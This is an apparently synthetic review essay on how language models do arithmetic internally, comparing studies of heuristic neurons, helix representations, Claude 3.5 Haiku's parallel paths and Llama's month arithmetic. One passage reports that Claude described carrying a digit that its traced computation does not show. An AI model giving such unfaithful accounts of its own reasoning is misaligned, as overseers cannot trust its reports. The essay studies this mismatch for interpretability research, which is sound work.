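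This argument removes a reason for believing in symbolic processes, but it isn't evidence against them. A device that follows a symbolic procedure unreliably, or follows one for a slightly different function, would also only approximate the ideal behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbolic systems, and they call for research on the networks' internal mechanisms to find out.

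The DISCOVER experiments, which share an author with that paper, supply part of the answer. Marr's algorithmic level covers both representations and the procedure that acts on them. The experiments are good evidence of symbolic representations, at least for the short, regular inputs the researchers chose, so symbols are more than a description of the problem. The experiments provide much less evidence about the procedure.

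Other researchers have studied the procedure directly. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* uses causal tests to compare small networks trained on number tasks with symbolic algorithms that update variables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) reports a three-stage procedure in language models. Attention heads in early layers convert tokens into abstract variables based on the relations between those tokens. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the token it stands for. Researchers could test this procedure by directly changing its intermediate result, the predicted variable.

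## Arithmetic in large language models

The edits to GPT-OSS show what its vectors hold for an arithmetic expression, but not how it works out the answer. Several studies of how other language models do arithmetic seem to contradict each other. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a large collection of simple rules and no single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and concluded that they run a version of the clock, the procedure Nanda and colleagues had proposed for small networks.

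The openly available models in these studies represent a number such as 226 as a single token. Llama 3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J has one for every number up to 361. Schoolbook addition works on separate digits, so to use it, these models would first have to recover the digits from the token.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained only an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division problem, such as "226 − 68 =". They used only problems that the model answered correctly.

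To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran interchange interventions between random pairs of problems, on one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When they fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's score, where 0% is the score with the whole model averaged and 100% is the intact model's score.

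They then looked at single hidden units, which this literature calls neurons. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough for good performance. For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons are important only for that operation.

For each important neuron, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of those results. Other neurons respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems the rule describes. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

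Two experiments tested whether the rules matter:

- **Removing one rule.** The researchers switched off all neurons that followed a given rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems.
- **Removing the rules for one problem.** They worked out which rules applied to a problem and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

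Nikankin and colleagues conclude that each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and that the correct answer scores highest because many of these small increases add up. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorisation. They argue this partly from the models' mistakes on simple problems, which a genuine algorithm should not make. When Llama3-8B gets a problem wrong, at least as many heuristics apply as when it gets one right, but the neurons add slightly less to the correct answer's score.

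The experiments show that the neurons matter and that the rules predict which problems they matter for. The experiments are weaker evidence that the neurons' contributions are unordered. Switching off a neuron that is inactive on a problem does no harm, so the second experiment would probably give the same result if the neurons were parts of an ordered procedure and the rules described when each was active. The account also includes some order, because neurons that respond to only one of the numbers often produce output that later layers use, instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

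### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They added instructions to the prompts because the models did much better with them. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models store a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they also call the version with four circles a helix. The periods suit decimal notation. For example, 36 and 56 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 because they share a last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

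To test this, they fitted a formula that turns the nine quantities into GPT-J's vector for the first number. They then ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the formula's vector for the original number, and measured how much the model's score for the original answer rose.

| Replacement vector | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
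| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix therefore has about 86% of the effect of the real vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data. But the correctly ordered helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation when the task was to divide a number by 5 and round down, multiply it by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models' vectors may contain further structure that the models use for these tasks.

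They describe GPT-J's procedure in four steps:

1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

There is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix. At some layers, a helix fit with nine quantities reproduced the effect of the last position's vector better than the top 27 principal components did. About 84% of the attention heads' combined effect comes from 20 of the 448 heads. When wave formulas in a, b and a + b replaced the actual values of the most important 1% of neurons, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

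Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers carry out the third step with trigonometric identities, as the clock requires, but they could not isolate this computation. In small networks, the clock and the pizza differ in exactly this step, and a good fit to the clock's formula turned out to be compatible with either. So the evidence supports circles for the inputs and the sum, but it doesn't show that the model runs the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together, partly because the helix for a + b has less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

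### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. They replaced its feed-forward layers with an imitation built from 30 million features that people can often label. For each prompt they studied, they made a graph of how the features influenced one another and the answer. They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

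For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, leading from a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" to one for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, and includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate only has to be within about five of the true sum, and no step needs to carry a digit.

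The feature for 6 and 9 also appears in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is consistent with a table of single-digit sums because 9 + 9 ends in 8. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 supply the intermediate result 9, and other features indicate that the calculation has not finished.

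Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method, and it can reproduce one regardless of how it adds.

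Part of Claude's reply was accurate, since it does use a memorised sum of 6 and 9. The graph contains nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. This does not quite prove that the model never carries, because the researchers remove minor influences from the graph and some of the computation remains unexplained, but Claude's reply is not evidence that it does. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses the general problem. We normally take a person's failure to explain something as a sign that they do not understand it, because the two abilities usually go together in people. A language model's answers can come from many parallel mechanisms, so one ability is a poor guide to another.

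### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model stores the months in a circle, but it does not get the answer by moving six places around it.

They used distributed alignment search to find directions that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month alone with 93% success and the number of months alone with 98%. Just after it, swaps of the starting month mostly failed, but swaps of the result succeeded 85% of the time. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and plain sums, except that the two numbers in a plain sum were harder to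 separate, with success rates of 62% and 64%.

The best evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum comes from swaps between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Such swaps produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month. In the other direction, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months produced February. Swaps in this direction worked about as often as the model answers questions about months correctly.

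The extra 100 is less surprising given the circles Feucht and colleagues found, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle, and the model would need other information to tell them apart.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. If the model moved around a circle of months, going past December would be no harder than stopping before it. When the model gave the wrong month, swapping its internal result into an addition problem still produced the right sum 63% of the time. Many of its errors therefore seem to happen when it converts the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

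### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to the directions holding the result of a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These included nearly all the neurons they had identified separately for months, weekdays and hours. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, before and after changes to these neurons.

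| Task | Amount added | Unaltered | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 1–7 | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 | 14 |
| Weekdays | 8–14 | 68 | 58 | 29 | 17 | 14 |
| Months | 1–12 | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 | 8 |
| Months | 13–24 | 65 | 71 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Hours | 1–24 | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 | 4 |
| Hours | 24–48 | 69 | 52 | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 1–100 | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 | 0.5 |

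"Only the 28 kept" means the researchers switched off the other neurons in layer 18. The rest of the model kept working, so the 28 neurons do not produce these answers alone. Flipping a neuron's sign reverses its contribution, which does more harm than removing it, probably because the model then gets information about the wrong sum.

Each of the 28 neurons has its own period. A neuron with period 10 that is active for a start time of 06:00 is also active for 16:00. Its output goes to the circle with the same period, so each group of neurons solves a small addition problem of its own. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an explanation by the company where many of the researchers work, uses the example of 6 + 8:

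- With period 2, both numbers leave remainder 0, and so does the sum.
- With period 5, the remainders are 1 and 3, and the sum has remainder 4.
- With period 10, 6 and 8 make 14, which has remainder 4.

Longer periods separate 14 from 4 and 24. Feucht and colleagues call this method base-10 addition because the periods suit decimal numbers, but it doesn't carry from one digit to the next.

Within a group, each neuron pushes towards or directly away from a fixed direction on the circle, with a strength set by its activation. The sum of these pushes points roughly to the correct remainder. Two neurons have period 2, and switching off just these two moves probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

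Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. For questions about hours, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the start time and the other on the number of hours. Multiplying them could produce the products that the clock's identities require. GPT-J's simpler neurons can't compute these products directly. But in plain addition, both sums in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, so Llama may not use the identities there either.

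Some of the evidence is less clear. To steer the model towards a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the positions on the circles ten times as strong as normal. Their account of weekdays also needs unusual numberings. Swaps between weekdays and plain sums fit best if Monday is 5, while steering works best if Saturday is 0. They chose these numberings after seeing the results and don't claim to understand them.

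The importance of the 28 neurons also varies with the wording of a question. On a question about the time of a flight, the unaltered model was right 39% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 20% when only the 28 neurons were kept and to 23% when they were removed, so for that wording the other neurons in layer 18 matter at least as much.

### Do the reports conflict?

The studies differ in more than their conclusions.

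| Study | Models | Prompts | Numbers | Unit of analysis | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Bare problems, four operations | Up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | About 200 neurons per layer | 96% of the correct answer's score, for the whole circuit |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Sums with instructions | 0–99 | Formulas for vectors and neurons | 86% of the effect of one number's vector; about 75% of the performance of top neurons |
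| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "calc: 36+59=" and varied text | Mostly 0–99 | Features in an imitation of the model | No overall figure |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Bare sums and questions about time | 1–100, and up to two cycles of time | 28 neurons in one layer | 86% accuracy on sums, against 95% normally |

The percentages in the last column can't be ranked because they measure different things. The 96% describes how strongly a circuit favours answers that the model already gets right, and doesn't measure what the circuit does. The 86% for the helix is about how one number is represented. The 86% for the 28 neurons is an accuracy measured with every other layer intact.

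The studies agree that in the open models, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, where feed-forward layers combine them. They also agree that some neurons respond to properties such as evenness, and others to ranges of values. The same neuron may fit two descriptions, one as a wave and one as a rule. Over a limited range of numbers, a wave with a long period is high for one stretch of results and low for the next, so a neuron that follows it could also be described as following a rule about a range. A neuron with period 2 could be described as following a rule about even numbers. Claude's path for the last digit resembles the circle with period 10, though nobody has shown that Claude stores digits on a circle.

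Researchers disagree about whether the models form the sum as an intermediate result. When the result of 6 + 8 is copied into a question about months, Llama produces "February". If every neuron simply raised the scores of certain number tokens, the copied result should favour the token "14", so later layers must be able to use the sum for something other than printing it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the bag of heuristics, but not against the individual rules, since many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled are in later layers and may help to turn the sum into a token.

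One could test this by changing the sum's position on the circles at layer 18 and observing those later neurons. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 should respond to the altered sum if it depends on the intermediate sum, but not if it works directly from the two original numbers.

The studies also haven't established how the feed-forward layers add positions on a circle, and the answer may differ between GPT-J and Llama because their neurons differ. They haven't shown that multiplication and division work the same way as addition either. These operations may not, because the helix fits related tasks poorly and each operation has separate neurons. Models that read numbers one digit at a time, such as Gemma-2-9B, would need further steps to combine the digits.

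The rest of the dispute is about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues seem to mean something like the column addition that children learn, which works for numbers of any size. No one has shown that any of these models does anything so general. But a procedure can have definite steps and intermediate results and still be unreliable or limited to small numbers. Llama's method for month arithmetic has an intermediate sum, and changing that sum usually changes the answer as the method predicts, so it is reasonable to call the method an algorithm, even though the model often fails at the last step.

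An algorithm can also do several things at once. Claude's two paths run in parallel, and finding a number from its last digit and approximate size is a sensible method. "Bag of heuristics" would be a better name than "algorithm" if the shortest accurate description were a list of the neurons and their rules. The 28 neurons in Llama can be described much more briefly, as adding the remainders for each period. Nikankin and colleagues give no comparable summary of the 3,200 neurons they studied for each operation.

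These algorithms are only partly symbolic. Claude's table of last digits is the closest to a symbolic rule. Llama's remainders are discrete, but the model represents them as positions on circles, and its neurons compute those positions only approximately.

### Partial accounts of large models

All four studies explain only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

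Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It has since shifted to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need ways to monitor internal activity. Another is that people need to investigate incidents in which models behaved badly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

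Some researchers are more optimistic about detailed accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites a related result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

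Anthropic changed its priorities based on which research it considers most useful now. The change is not evidence that large models lack algorithms, and it does not weaken the evidence for particular ones. For example, copying a sum into a question about months has the same effect whether or not anyone can explain how Llama writes an essay.

Without a complete account, such a finding has limited reach, because the unexplained parts of a model may contain other ways of getting the same answer. With the 28 neurons removed, Llama still gets 24% of sums right, almost fifty times the rate expected by chance. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is typical of language models, in which several combinations of mechanisms may each be enough for a task and none may be necessary. The question about the flight suggests that a different mechanism may also take over when the wording changes. A claim that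 a language model runs an algorithm therefore has to specify which inputs researchers tested.

Interpreting more neurons would help, but it would not settle which algorithm a model runs. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the neurons that mattered most, but those labels did not rule out the different procedure that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for two of the same models.
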